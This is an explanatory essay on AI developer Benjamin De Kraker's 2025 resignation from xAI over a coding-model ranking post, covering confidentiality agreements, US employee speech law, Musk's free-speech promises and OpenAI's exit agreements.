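# Benjamin De Kraker on free speech and confidentiality for AI lab employees

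## The Grok 3 post and De Kraker's resignation from xAI

Benjamin De Kraker is an AI developer who resigned from Elon Musk's company xAI in February 2025. By his account, xAI had told him to delete a post on the social network X or lose his job. The post ranked AI models by how well they write code and placed Grok 3, which xAI had announced but not yet released, fourth. De Kraker left the post up, quit, and explained why in a second, much longer post, which the technology press picked up within a day. The episode involved a junior employee and a nine-line list, but it raised the issue of how much employees may write in public about the products they help build, which every AI company has to settle with its staff.

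### De Kraker, xAI and X

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a competitor to OpenAI, the ChatGPT maker he had helped create. xAI's main product is Grok, a name that covers both a chatbot and the large language models behind it, which are programs trained on vast quantities of text to produce text and code. Musk also owned X, which he had bought in 2022, when it was still Twitter, for $44 billion and with a promise to "protect free speech", according to MSPoweruser's *The irony*. De Kraker was therefore writing about his employer's models on a platform that belonged to his employer's chief executive. In February 2025 xAI and X were still separate companies under Musk's control, but they merged the following month. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued the AI company at $250 billion, according to Sherry (2026), in *Elon Musk Admits xAI 'Wasn't Built Right'*.

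De Kraker already had a following on X when he joined xAI's human data team in 2024. One 2026 report mistakenly says he was working at xAI in March 2025, a month after he had publicly resigned. A human data team makes the examples from which a model learns. A member might write a correct solution to a programming problem, or compare two of the model's answers and mark the better one. *Software Engineering Specialist*, an xAI advertisement for a job on the team, asks for people to produce accurately labelled data and build datasets for training and benchmarking, working closely with the technical staff. xAI calls such workers "AI tutors". Muchai, in *Delete or get fired*, puts their number at more than 900 around the time of the resignation, based on internal Slack records. Al-Sibai, in *Fire in the Hole*, gives about 1,500 workers and contractors at a later date.

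Most of the press nevertheless called De Kraker an engineer. The label may have come from job titles like the one in the xAI advertisement, which includes "Software Engineering" although the text beneath calls the successful applicant an "AI Coding Tutor". Nothing shows that De Kraker held that particular job. He wrote that he had spent most of his time on one feature of Grok with a hard-working team, which sounds like more than labelling data, and he described himself as a "low-level employee". Sherry's description of him as a former member of the human data team is the safest. The difference matters somewhat because readers may assume that an "engineer" built Grok 3 and had seen its test results. De Kraker said that he did not know how the model would compare with its rivals.

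### The ranking post

Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird" that an xAI engineer was forced to resign* (2025) reproduces the ranking post and dates it 8 February 2025. De Kraker introduced it as the current ranking for code and added "my opinion" in brackets. His list follows, with his remarks in the last column.

| Place | Model | Maker | De Kraker's remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ChatGPT o1-pro | OpenAI | |
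| 2 | o1 | OpenAI | |
| 3 | o3-mini | OpenAI | "all kind of tied" (of the first three) |
| 4 | Grok 3 | xAI | "expected, tbd" |
| 5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | |
| 6 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | |
| 7 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | |
| 8 | Grok 2 | xAI | |
| 9 | Gemini 2.0 Pro Series | Google | "might be higher, will probably move up" |

The letters "tbd" stand for "to be determined". Grok 3 was the only model on the list that the public could not yet try, so its place was a forecast. The forecast was fairly favourable, since De Kraker put Grok 3 behind only three OpenAI models, which he rated roughly level, and ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a favourite of programmers at the time. Muchai reports that Grok 3 came second, which counts the three OpenAI models as one place. TechIssuesToday reports that when other users took the ranking as a criticism, De Kraker answered that "Beating Claude 3.5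 at code would make it very good". If anything on the list was unflattering to xAI, it was the eighth place for Grok 2, the model the company was then offering to customers, but De Kraker mentions no complaint about that.

Some reports date the post to 9 February. The one-day difference probably arises because X displays times in the reader's own time zone, so a post made in the evening in America can show the next day's date in Europe. Muchai's date for the resignation, 12 January, is clearly wrong. In the same article, Muchai places the resignation in the week of Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI, which was in February. OpenAI also did not release o3-mini, third on De Kraker's list, until 31 January.

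### The deletion demand

De Kraker is the only source for what happened between 8 and 12 February. He wrote that xAI contacted him about the post and gave him a choice between deleting it and losing his job. He said the reason was that he had acknowledged the existence of Grok 3. In what he called its "official demand", the company treated even the words "Grok 3 – TBD" as confidential. He thought this was absurd because xAI's blog and Musk had already discussed the model publicly.

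He also suspected that the company was angry that he had not guessed a higher place for Grok 3. "Maybe. Probably," he wrote. When an X user, Berk Sozer, told him that xAI had wanted to hear that Grok 3 was the best model ever and had invented a pretext, De Kraker replied that this was possible "and also ridiculous". Al-Sibai goes further in *Elon Musk's AI Company Just Sacked an Engineer*, suggesting that the threat came because De Kraker had been honest about what Grok 3 could do. This claim has little support, because De Kraker would have had to know what Grok 3 could do, and he said in the same post that he did not.

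None of the press reports reproduces the demand, names its sender, or gives the date De Kraker received it. TechIssuesToday, which published within hours of the resignation, noted that neither xAI nor Musk had commented. The later reports, up to Sherry's in March 2026, contain no statement from xAI about the ranking post either. De Kraker is therefore the only source for the demand, its wording, the threat of dismissal and the stated reason.

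There are some reasons to believe him. He made the accusation immediately, in detail and under his own name, on a platform where his former colleagues could reply, and nobody has publicly contradicted him. But their silence is weak evidence, because companies seldom discuss individual employees in public, and a reply from xAI would have prolonged an embarrassing story a few days before a product launch. It is also quite possible that De Kraker described the demand honestly but left something out, such as a broader complaint about his posts. In March 2026 he said he had been reprimanded earlier for a post asking his followers how to improve Grok, so the ranking post may not have been the first source of friction. He is the only source for both the demand and the earlier reprimand.

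### The resignation and Musk's reply

"I thought about just deleting the damn thing," De Kraker wrote, but he explained that giving up one mild opinion makes it easier to give up the next. He kept the post and resigned before xAI could dismiss him. His announcement, which Windows Central dates to 12 February 2025, quoted the ranking post, so the demand to delete it gave the list a far larger audience than it would otherwise have had.

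The announcement was more sad than hostile. De Kraker hoped that Musk and xAI would "win", and he refused to name the feature he had worked on because that would be real confidential information. When other users pressed him on whether xAI was entitled to make such a rule, he agreed that it was. But he complained that the rule was "absurd and ridiculous" and came from a company whose leaders presented themselves as champions of free speech.

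Several headlines wrongly reported that De Kraker was dismissed. Al-Sibai's headline said xAI had sacked an engineer, but the article said the company had forced him to resign. MSPoweruser's headline said Musk had fired an engineer, but the article said he had resigned. By his own account, De Kraker resigned under threat of dismissal. Whether he was forced out is a matter of judgement, since he could have kept the job by deleting the post. The claim that Musk fired him is wrong because he resigned, and there is no sign that Musk had anything to do with the demand that he delete the post.

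Musk replied "That's weird" under the announcement on 12 February, and De Kraker answered that it was indeed "pretty weird". Musk's remark is the nearest thing to a response from the company's side, but it is ambiguous. Windows Central took him to mean that the treatment of De Kraker was weird, which is the natural reading and would suggest that the chief executive had not known of the demand. But he could as easily have been doubting the story. Musk did not confirm or deny that xAI had made the demand, and he did not promise to look into it. Al-Sibai found no further news of the case and concluded that Musk had probably not tried to get De Kraker his job back, or else that De Kraker had declined.

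xAI had released Grok 3 by 18 February, less than a week after the resignation, so the model's existence was no longer secret, if it ever had been. Slashdot's *xAI Releases Its Latest Flagship Model, Grok 3* reports that the company's own test results, released with the model, put it ahead of GPT-4o in mathematics and science. By March 2026, according to Sherry, De Kraker was developing AI-powered training aids for the Naval Welding Institute.

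### Non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements

Disputes of this kind usually involve one of two sorts of contract, and accounts of them often confuse the two. A non-disclosure agreement is a promise not to reveal specified information, while a non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise. The Speak Out Act, a 2022 US law on sexual assault and harassment disputes, does not apply to a post about coding models, but its definitions illustrate the difference well. Civic Source's *42 U.S.C. § 19402* gives the text. Under the Act, a nondisclosure clause requires the parties not to "disclose or discuss" certain conduct, a settlement about it, or information that the contract covers. A nondisparagement clause requires one or more parties not to make "a negative statement" about another party in connection with the contract or dispute.

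Non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements restrict different things, as two invented cases show. Suppose that Anna works for an AI company and has signed a non-disclosure agreement that covers release plans. She writes on X, "Our next model comes out on 3 June, and it is wonderful." Her post praises the company, so it wouldn't breach a non-disparagement agreement, but it breaches her non-disclosure agreement because the date was secret. Now suppose that Ben signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left the same company. He writes that its chatbot, which anybody can try for free, makes more arithmetic mistakes than its competitors do. He has revealed nothing secret, so his post wouldn't breach Anna's agreement, but it breaches his own even if it is true.

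The reason De Kraker says xAI gave him fits Anna's case, because it concerned a piece of information, the existence of Grok 3, and would have applied just as well had he put the model at the top of the list. The motive he suspected fits Ben's case, because it concerned how good the post made the company look. No report says he had signed a non-disparagement agreement, and he did not claim to have. A company does not need one to object to an employee's posts, because most private employers in the United States can dismiss staff for almost any reason the law does not specifically forbid. Such an agreement matters most once a person has left and the employer can no longer threaten to fire them.

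De Kraker's contract with xAI is not public. Windows Central wrote that the existence of Grok 3 was not under a non-disclosure agreement, but it inferred this from xAI's earlier acknowledgement of the model. A non-disclosure agreement may exempt information that is already public, but it may also forbid staff to discuss unreleased products at all.

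## What counts as confidential: De Kraker's argument and its critics

De Kraker's resignation post contains an argument that the ranking post was not confidential. He wrote it as a complaint rather than a proof, but its steps are clear enough:

1. xAI and Musk had already announced Grok 3, so its existence was public.
2. The model's fourth place was a guess, and he had labelled it as his opinion.
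3. He did not know how Grok 3 would compare with its rivals, so the guess gave away no inside knowledge.
4. The post therefore disclosed nothing confidential.

De Kraker's argument depends on a distinction between public facts, opinions and inside information, meaning facts that a person knows only through the job. His example of inside information was the Grok feature he had refused to name, though he added that he might name it after its release. Even by mentioning it, he revealed that xAI had an unreleased feature in development. That is arguably more than readers learned from the ranking post, though they would have assumed as much about any software company.

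### Grok 3 as a public fact

Grok 3's existence was public before 8 February 2025. In the summer of 2024 Musk promised that it would be the "world's most powerful AI by every metric by December", according to The Decoder. On 23 December xAI (2024) wrote on its blog that Grok 3, its "most powerful model yet", was "currently training". In early January Musk wrote on X that the model was "coming soon" and that xAI had finished pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from text, using ten times as much computing power as for Grok 2 (Shilov, *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*). Anyone who followed the company therefore knew the model's name, its rough scale and how far its training had got. The ranking post added nothing to this, and it gave no release date, which was probably the more sensitive matter after Musk's December deadline had passed.

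Some X users still thought De Kraker was in the wrong. TechIssuesToday reports that one of them, Shiraz Akmal, suggested he might have breached confidentiality by discussing an unreleased project. De Kraker answered that xAI had already acknowledged Grok 3 in its own blog posts. This is a good reply to the charge that he revealed the model's existence, but a weaker one to Akmal's suggestion, because an employer can object to staff discussing an unreleased product even when the public knows it is coming.

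US trade secret law supports De Kraker's argument about the existence of Grok 3. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, the main federal statute, protects information only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because competitors do not generally know it and cannot easily find it out by proper means. Grok 3's existence met neither condition, since xAI had announced it publicly and OpenAI could read about it on X.

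But announcing a product does not make everything about it public. xAI later sued OpenAI, accusing it of obtaining trade secrets through former xAI employees. The secrets xAI claimed included "internal product roadmaps" and "confidential performance metrics", according to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI files amended complaint against OpenAI*. An employee who published an unreleased model's score on a coding test would be disclosing such a metric, even if the model's name had been public for months, but an employee who guessed that the model would place fourth would not. The list is only xAI's view of what its secrets are. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in June 2026 because xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI misappropriated anything, and she did not allow xAI to amend it again, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

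### An insider's guess

De Kraker labeled his ranking post "my opinion," but that does not settle whether it was confidential, because an insider's opinion can carry information that an outsider's does not. Any programmer who had read xAI's blog could have written the same post, but readers who knew where De Kraker worked might reasonably have given his guess more weight.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Grok 3 will be the best model for code. The reader also thinks an xAI employee would rank it below first 20% of the time if it were the best, and 60% of the time if it were not. If the employee ranks it fourth, the reader should lower the chance to 25%, because a ranking below first is three times as likely if the model is not the best. If the reader believes the employee has seen nothing of the model, the two percentages should be equal and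 the chance stays at 50%.

The ranking post left it largely unclear which of these applied. "Expected" could mean that De Kraker expected Grok 3 to come fourth, or that people at xAI did. In the resignation post on 12 February, he wrote for the first time that he did not know where the model would "stack up".

Even that statement leaves a gap in his argument. Someone can work with a model's answers every day and form an impression of them without knowing how the model compares with OpenAI's. De Kraker did not say whether he had used Grok 3 or heard colleagues discuss its test results. If he had done either, some inside information may have gone into his guess, whatever he called it. Otherwise, the guess was about as informative as any other programmer's. Either way, it revealed little, because it only placed Grok 3 somewhere between o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and he had marked it as undetermined.

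TechIssuesToday reports that after he resigned, De Kraker also said he was "proud of what we worked on" and suggested that the results would speak for themselves "soon". Readers might take this favourable opinion more seriously, too, because of where he had worked.

### Contracts and control over a launch

A confidentiality agreement can cover more than trade secrets. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer whom it accused of stealing its technology. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) lists breach of Li's confidentiality agreement and misappropriation of trade secrets as separate claims, so xAI could in principle win on the contract even if it failed to prove that the information was a trade secret. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology* quotes part of the agreement's definition of protected information, which includes "processes" and "ideas"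 as well as trade secrets, and "ideas" alone could cover most of what an employee hears at work.

De Kraker may have signed something similar. If it had the usual exception for public information, using the name "Grok 3" would not have breached it. xAI would have had a better case under a rule against commenting on unreleased products without permission. Such a rule would cover the whole ranking post, whether its contents were secret, true or just opinion.

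There are sensible reasons for this rule. Customers and journalists may treat an employee's remark as the company's own view, particularly in the last weeks before a launch. If staff may praise the models they like and say nothing about the others, outsiders will soon learn to take silence as a sign of a poor opinion. A blanket rule prevents this. A company may also want to choose when the public connects a model's name with its performance. xAI did this with Grok 3 by entering an early version under the codename "chocolate" in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of unnamed models (xAI, *Grok 3 Beta*, 2025).

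These reasons support a rule against unauthorised comment, but De Kraker says xAI gave him a different reason, that the mention of Grok 3 was itself confidential. If his account is accurate, xAI chose a poor argument when it may have had a better one. Nothing shows whether xAI had such a rule in February 2025 or enforced it evenly.

Uneven enforcement is what Berk Sozer and Al-Sibai suspected, since both guessed that the low placing was the real offence.

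Musk's public statements make this more plausible. On 13 February, the day after De Kraker's announcement, Musk told a conference in Dubai by video link that Grok 3 was "scary smart", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says xAI's 'Scary Smart' Next Model Chatbot Coming in Weeks* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Musk claims Grok 3 is 'outperforming' rivals, with full release imminent* (2025) quotes him as saying that in the tests so far it was "outperforming anything that's been released". An employee's forecast of fourth place was hard to reconcile with these claims.

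The evidence is still circumstantial. It would help to know how xAI treated employees who praised Grok 3 before its release, but the reports on De Kraker's case do not cover this. xAI may also have both objected to the low placing and sincerely thought it confidential, for example if a manager believed that readers would take fourth place as a leak of internal results.

### Grok 3's coding results at launch

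xAI published its test results for Grok 3 on 19 February, eleven days after the ranking post. For coding it used LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and took problems from October 2024 to February 2025. The table sets xAI's scores for models answering without extended reasoning beside De Kraker's places.

| Model tested by xAI | Problems solved | De Kraker's place |
|---|---|---|
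| Grok 3 | 57.0% | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.2% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 36.0% | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 6 (he wrote only "DeepSeek") |
| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 7 |

De Kraker had ranked Grok 3 above all four of these competitors, and xAI's figures support him. He was less accurate about the OpenAI models at the top of his list. These were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so the fair comparison is with Grok 3's own reasoning mode, "Think". In that mode Grok 3 scored 79.4% on LiveCodeBench, and the smaller Grok 3 mini scored 80.4%. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that both models outperformed o3-mini at its high setting, which suggests that De Kraker ranked Grok 3 too low by placing it fourth.

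xAI's figures need some caution. Contest problems are self-contained puzzles, whereas a programmer ranking models "for code" may care more about how well they handle a large existing program. The amount of computation also affects the scores, and xAI did not specify how much its reasoning models had used in the comparison with o3-mini. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) describes an argument of this kind about the mathematics results. xAI had obtained its headline score of 93.3% on a mathematics competition with a method that samples 64 answers to each question and takes the most common one, which is a considerable advantage over a single attempt.

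The launch results weakly support De Kraker's claim that he was guessing. If he had been passing on the internal tests that Musk described in Dubai, he would presumably have put Grok 3 first, though he might have seen an earlier and worse version of the model. Whether the post was confidential depends on what he knew and disclosed on 8 February, not on how accurate his forecast was. The post could also have harmed xAI even if he was guessing, since an insider's mistaken guess can damage a product's reputation just as a leak can. In that case, the complaint would be that he undercut the product, not that he revealed a secret.

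### Sulaiman Ghori's podcast interview

A later departure from xAI gives a much clearer example of inside information. In January 2026 Sulaiman Ghori, a member of the company's technical staff, talked about its operations for 71 minutes on the podcast *Relentless*, and he left xAI within days. Ghori worked on Macrohard, a project to automate office work. According to eWeek's *Elon Musk's xAI Is Testing 'Employees' That Aren't Human* (2026), he disclosed that xAI was testing "human emulators", AI systems that operate a computer as an office worker would. The company eventually wanted to run up to a million of them, and to do so cheaply it was considering paying Tesla owners for the use of their parked cars' computers. Ghori also said that one engineer was working on a project with about 20 AI agents, and that xAI valued each change to its main body of code at about $2.5 million.

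Ghori presented these as facts he had learned at work, and an outsider could not have learned most of them from xAI's blog. The plans for the emulators and the parked Teslas also look like the "internal product roadmaps" that xAI claimed as trade secrets in its suit against OpenAI. Some of the interview repeated public information, such as xAI's boast in December 2024 that it built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Ghori added an insider's explanation of that speed, which was that the company used a temporary lease and a kind of permit normally meant for travelling carnivals.

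There is not enough evidence to conclude that xAI dismissed Ghori for the interview. IBTimes UK's *The 71-Minute Podcast that Cost an xAI Engineer his Job* makes that claim in its headline but supports it only with the timing and what "many believe". It also mentions that he had been praising the company and recruiting for his team a few days earlier, which makes a planned exit less likely but does not establish a dismissal. Briefly's *10 quotes about xAI and Elon Musk from the engineer*, which reproduces extracts from Business Insider, says that neither xAI nor Musk commented and that Ghori had not publicly explained his departure. His case is useful for comparing what the two men disclosed, but not for working out how xAI punishes disclosure.

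Another technology podcast, Members of Technical Staff, asked in *xAI Engineer Fired for Podcasting?* whether Ghori had released secrets or had simply failed to get approval for the interview. If approval was the problem, his case is more like De Kraker's than what the two men said publicly would suggest, because De Kraker does not mention asking anyone at xAI before he posted his ranking.

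## Free speech at a company that campaigns for it

De Kraker complained about free speech as well as confidentiality. A complaint like his can appeal to a legal right, by claiming that the law forbids an employer to punish the opinion, or to a norm that employers should tolerate harmless opinions even when the law doesn't require it. It can also appeal to consistency, by arguing that this employer should tolerate such opinions because it tells everyone else to.

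De Kraker conceded the legal point as soon as somebody raised it, telling one X user, "Oh I didn't say they didn't have the RIGHT to do it," according to TechIssuesToday. He appealed to free speech as a norm, calling the ranking post a "harmless personal opinion". He also accused leaders who "supposedly champion free speech and openness" of inconsistency.

The norm is separate from the charge of inconsistency. A company can treat its staff too harshly without ever having mentioned free speech, and its rule about unreleased products can be sensible even if it boasts about free speech. Inconsistency is usually easier to prove, but it helps the employee less. xAI could have resolved it by dropping the slogan, so only the norm gives a reason why the post should have stayed up.

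John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the threat of losing a livelihood silences people who depend on others for their income as effectively as a law would. On this view, it hardly matters that the threat to De Kraker came from a company rather than a government. But Mill was thinking of people whom a whole society refused to employ, mainly because of their views on religion. De Kraker stood to lose one job over a remark about his employer's product, and he expected to "get another job, or build one".

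Employers also have more at stake when staff discuss the product than when they discuss religion, so the norm is weaker for discussion of the product, but it still counts against a disproportionate response. xAI could have asked De Kraker to remove the line about Grok 3 or to add that he was not speaking for the company. By his account, it only let him choose between deleting the post and losing his job, which seems excessive for a fairly favourable forecast in a nine-line list.

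### The slippery slope

De Kraker said he didn't delete the post because once a person starts "giving up holding mild personal opinions, the slope becomes very slippery". This slightly misdescribes the demand. xAI wanted him to stop publishing an opinion, and he could have deleted the post without changing his mind.

A slippery slope also needs something that pushes a person from one step to the next. Habit might do this, since giving way may be less painful the second time. The employer might too, because a manager who gets his way by threatening to fire someone over a trivial post has little reason not to repeat the threat.

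But an employee who deletes a list of coding models can still refuse to tell customers that a faulty product is safe, because the second request is much worse. Resigning over a trivial demand also means the employee won't be there to refuse a serious one.

The argument is stronger if De Kraker has correctly reported the reason xAI gave him. If the company had told him to get permission before posting about unreleased products, he could have obeyed and known what the rule covered. But he says it called the name of a publicly announced model confidential. If he accepted that, it would be hard to identify a limit on what the company could call confidential.

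### Employee speech law

De Kraker was right to concede the legal point, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from restricting speech but does not bind private employers such as xAI. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *Despite what he says, Elon Musk will not pay your legal bills* (2023) states that "employees do not have free speech rights at work." This is a little too broad, since some statutes protect speech on particular subjects.

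The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees, unionized or not, the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection" on matters such as pay, hours and working conditions. An employee who speaks alone can also be protected if they speak for colleagues or try to get them to act. De Kraker did neither in his ranking post, which was about how well nine models write code.

The Supreme Court has also ruled against employees who attacked their employer's product. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), it upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets calling their station's programmes second-rate. The technicians were in a labour dispute with the station, but the leaflets did not mention it. De Kraker's post was far milder, but it had no connection to a labour dispute.

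De Kraker might have done better to challenge any rule behind the demand. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the Act, can strike down a workplace rule so broad that it deters staff from discussing their pay or working conditions. The Board might strike down a ban on all public comment about xAI, but probably not one limited to comment about unreleased models.

California, where xAI had its headquarters, gives employees some further protection, but it could have helped De Kraker only if he worked in the state. Its Labor Code bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities. It also protects employees who disclose their working conditions, though this rule does not cover proprietary information. A ranking of coding models is neither political activity nor a disclosure of working conditions. Another section lets employees claim lost wages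 if an employer punishes them for lawful conduct outside working hours, but California courts have read it as a way to enforce existing rights, not as a new right to say anything off duty.

De Kraker's legal position would have been different if he had reported a danger, because whistleblower law protects some such reports. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in California in June 2026, alleging that it fired him for raising concerns about Grok's safety (Bloomberg Government, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026).

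### Musk's statements on free speech

Musk called himself a "free speech absolutist" in March 2022, a month before he agreed to buy Twitter. When he announced the deal in April, he described free speech as "the bedrock of a functioning democracy" and Twitter as a "digital town square". He also wrote that he hoped even his worst critics would stay on the site, "because that is what free speech means". The next day he said that by free speech he meant speech "which matches the law", and that he opposed censorship that went far beyond the law.

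After these statements about what a social network should allow, Musk promised in August 2023 that X would pay the legal costs of anyone whose employer had "unfairly treated" them for what they posted or liked there. Fortune (2023) reported that he set "no limit" on the cost and said X would "go after the boards of directors of the companies too".

When Musk offered to pay users' legal costs, he did not explain how anyone could apply, according to GBH's *Musk vows to pay legal costs for users who get in trouble* (2023), or what counted as unfair treatment, according to The Washington Times (2023). Ohio Employer Law Blog called the offer "complete and total rubbish" and predicted that Musk would not pay.

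That prediction was wrong in at least one prominent case. In February 2024, a year before xAI threatened De Kraker over his posts, the actor Gina Carano sued Disney, and X paid for the lawsuit. Disney's Lucasfilm had dropped her from the series *The Mandalorian* three years earlier over her social media posts. Carano relied partly on California's protection for political activity, and the two sides settled in August 2025.

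Musk used similar language to recruit for xAI. In May 2024 he invited people to join if they believed in "maximally rigorous pursuit of the truth, without regard to popularity or political correctness", according to Fortune (2024). This was a slogan about xAI's mission, not a promise about what staff could post. But an applicant could reasonably have inferred that the company would tolerate an honest guess that OpenAI's models were better at code.

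### The SpaceX letter

Musk's companies had already faced a more serious dispute about employee speech. In the summer of 2022, after he had agreed to buy Twitter but before he owned it, SpaceX employees circulated an open letter inside the company about his public behaviour. They called his behaviour "a frequent source of distraction and embarrassment for us" (quoted in Stephens, 2026, *NLRB drops claim SpaceX engineers were fired for Musk-critical open letter*). Their lawyers said the letter protested against "inappropriate, disparaging, sexually charged comments on Twitter" (Eidelson and Grush, 2024).

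SpaceX fired eight engineers over their involvement in the letter. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, told staff that the letter had made other employees feel pressured to sign something they did not believe. Such pressure could justify disciplining people for how they collected signatures, but it is a weaker reason to fire them for what they wrote.

The letter had a much better claim to legal protection than De Kraker's post because several employees had acted together to complain about how their chief executive's conduct affected them at work. In January 2024 a regional director of the National Labor Relations Board issued a complaint against SpaceX, alleging that it had illegally interrogated, surveilled and retaliated against workers. SpaceX responded by suing the board, arguing that the agency's structure was unconstitutional because it limits the president's power to remove officials.

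The board dropped the case on 9 February 2026 without deciding whether the dismissals were legal. The National Mediation Board, which oversees labour relations at railways and airlines under a separate law, the Railway Labor Act, had concluded the month before that SpaceX came under its authority (Proskauer's *What's Next After NLRB Dismissal of SpaceX Suit* gives the background). The labour board relied on that opinion and told the engineers' lawyers in a letter that it "lacks jurisdiction over the employer" (quoted in Insurance Journal's *Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk’s SpaceX*, 2026).

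The eight engineers waited almost four years and got no ruling from the board on their dismissal. The decision may also affect xAI's staff, since SpaceX bought xAI in the same month. An AI developer does not look much like an airline, and xAI's staff could argue that their work has nothing to do with transport. The problem did not arise in February 2025 because xAI was still a separate company.

### The charge of hypocrisy

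Al-Sibai treated De Kraker's case as further evidence that Musk's "free speech absolutism" "seldom holds up in practice". MSPoweruser made a similar point by putting "The irony" in its headline.

Musk's defenders can reply that running a platform is different from employing people. A newspaper can print letters attacking its editor and still forbid its reporters to discuss next week's front page. X left both the ranking post and the resignation post online, and Musk's reply, "That's weird", drew more attention to the resignation. De Kraker had free speech if the term means that a social network should carry whatever is legal.

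This is a good answer to anyone who relies only on what Musk said when he bought Twitter, but it does not cover his offer of August 2023, which was about employers. Taken literally, that offer fitted De Kraker's case very well, because his employer had threatened him over a post on X. There is no sign that he asked Musk to pay for a lawsuit, which would have been against one of Musk's own companies.

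A defender could still point to the word "unfairly" and argue that it is fair to punish staff for undercutting a product before its launch. Carano's case fits this reading, because her posts were about politics, not the quality of Disney's programmes. It is consistent to believe that employers should not interfere with their staff's politics but may control what they say about the product. Musk has not made this distinction himself, and his offer made no exception for posts about an employer's products.

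Even that narrower principle would not excuse the SpaceX dismissals. The engineers had criticised Musk's public behaviour in a letter to their colleagues, without criticising a rocket or revealing its launch date. The charge of hypocrisy is therefore better supported in the SpaceX case than in De Kraker's, where nothing shows that Musk knew of the demand before the resignation.

### De Kraker's account in March 2026

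De Kraker returned to the subject in March 2026, after Musk admitted that xAI "was not built right". He quoted one of Musk's posts and added, "some of us tried to alert you that there were problems, chief." Sherry reports that he then gave details of his earlier reprimand. The morning after he asked his followers on X how to improve Grok, he said, he found "a threatening email from my main supervisor", who told him "NEVER to ask for ideas to improve Grok ever again".

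Many companies refuse ideas from the public because the people who send them may later demand payment or credit, and the supervisor may have had the same concern. But Musk made a similar request in June 2025, when he asked X users to reply with "divisive facts" for training Grok. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Is Dipping Into the Rejected Candidates Pile*, De Kraker also complained that Musk's talk of a "flat structure", in which anyone could contribute, was little more than marketing.

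Sherry writes that management then suspended De Kraker's X account. Gizmodo adds that xAI told him to delete the post, and it reports the suspension but doesn't say who suspended the account. This matters because X and xAI were separate companies throughout De Kraker's time at xAI, so xAI's managers would have needed somebody at X to suspend it. X might also have suspended the account for an unrelated reason, and De Kraker might have inferred a connection from the timing. The suspension cannot have been permanent, because he announced his resignation from xAI on X.

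If xAI did arrange the suspension, then an employer used the platform to punish an employee for a post, and the distinction between platform and employer fails in this case. That would breach Musk's promises much more seriously than the deletion demand. The suspension is also the least documented part of the story, as no notice of suspension, date or name has been published. Neither report includes a reply from xAI.

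xAI's threat to dismiss De Kraker is less surprising if it regarded the ranking post as a second offence. Neither report mentions whether he deleted the first post when told to. If he did, he had already given way once, and the slope he wrote about in his resignation was not purely hypothetical.

De Kraker blamed the "middle managers and busybodies" he said filled the company. He suspected they had kept many of its basic problems "hidden from Elon until very recently". Gizmodo blamed Musk and doubted that working conditions at xAI would improve while he remained in charge.

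De Kraker's version fits his long-standing goodwill towards Musk, but it is weak because Musk replied to the resignation post in February 2025 and so had known about at least one of these complaints for thirteen months. Gizmodo's version is not well supported either, since it relies on Musk's general management style and gives no evidence that he wanted staff silenced in this way. Musk may have read the complaint, found it odd and done nothing.

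## Product opinions and risk warnings: the OpenAI agreements and the Right to Warn letter

De Kraker resigned over an opinion that he called harmless. Nine months earlier, OpenAI staff had been in a dispute about much more serious speech. In May 2024 a journalist revealed that OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise it, and in June a group made up mostly of current and former OpenAI staff asked AI companies for the freedom to warn the public about dangerous AI. De Kraker is not known to have compared his case with theirs, but the comparison helps show how much protection his kind of post deserves.

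### OpenAI's exit agreements

The exit papers contained a non-disclosure clause and a non-disparagement clause. Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that they barred departing employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. OpenAI threatened these employees' equity because it could no longer threaten them with dismissal.

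Technology firms often give staff a large part of their pay as equity, a share in the company's value. Equity "vests" in stages, and employees normally regard vested equity as theirs. OpenAI's papers required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days or lose their vested equity, so OpenAI was offering them something they had already earned in return for their silence.

A second Vox article, on 22 May, described how OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign. In two cases the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative insisted on the deadline. Another, who wanted two more weeks, got a warning that not signing "could impact your equity". After one departing employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat, saying he might keep his equity but would not be able to sell it. Shares in a private company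 have no open market, so OpenAI's staff depended on occasional sales that the company organised, known as tender offers. OpenAI could make people's equity nearly worthless to them by excluding them from these sales, and still truthfully say that it had never taken any away.

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. He had resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly in trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than humans). In a statement reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, Kokotajlo wrote that he and his wife had decided his freedom to speak was worth more than the equity. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) value the equity at nearly $2 million in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Piper first reported that he had given it up, but OpenAI restored it after the story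 came out.

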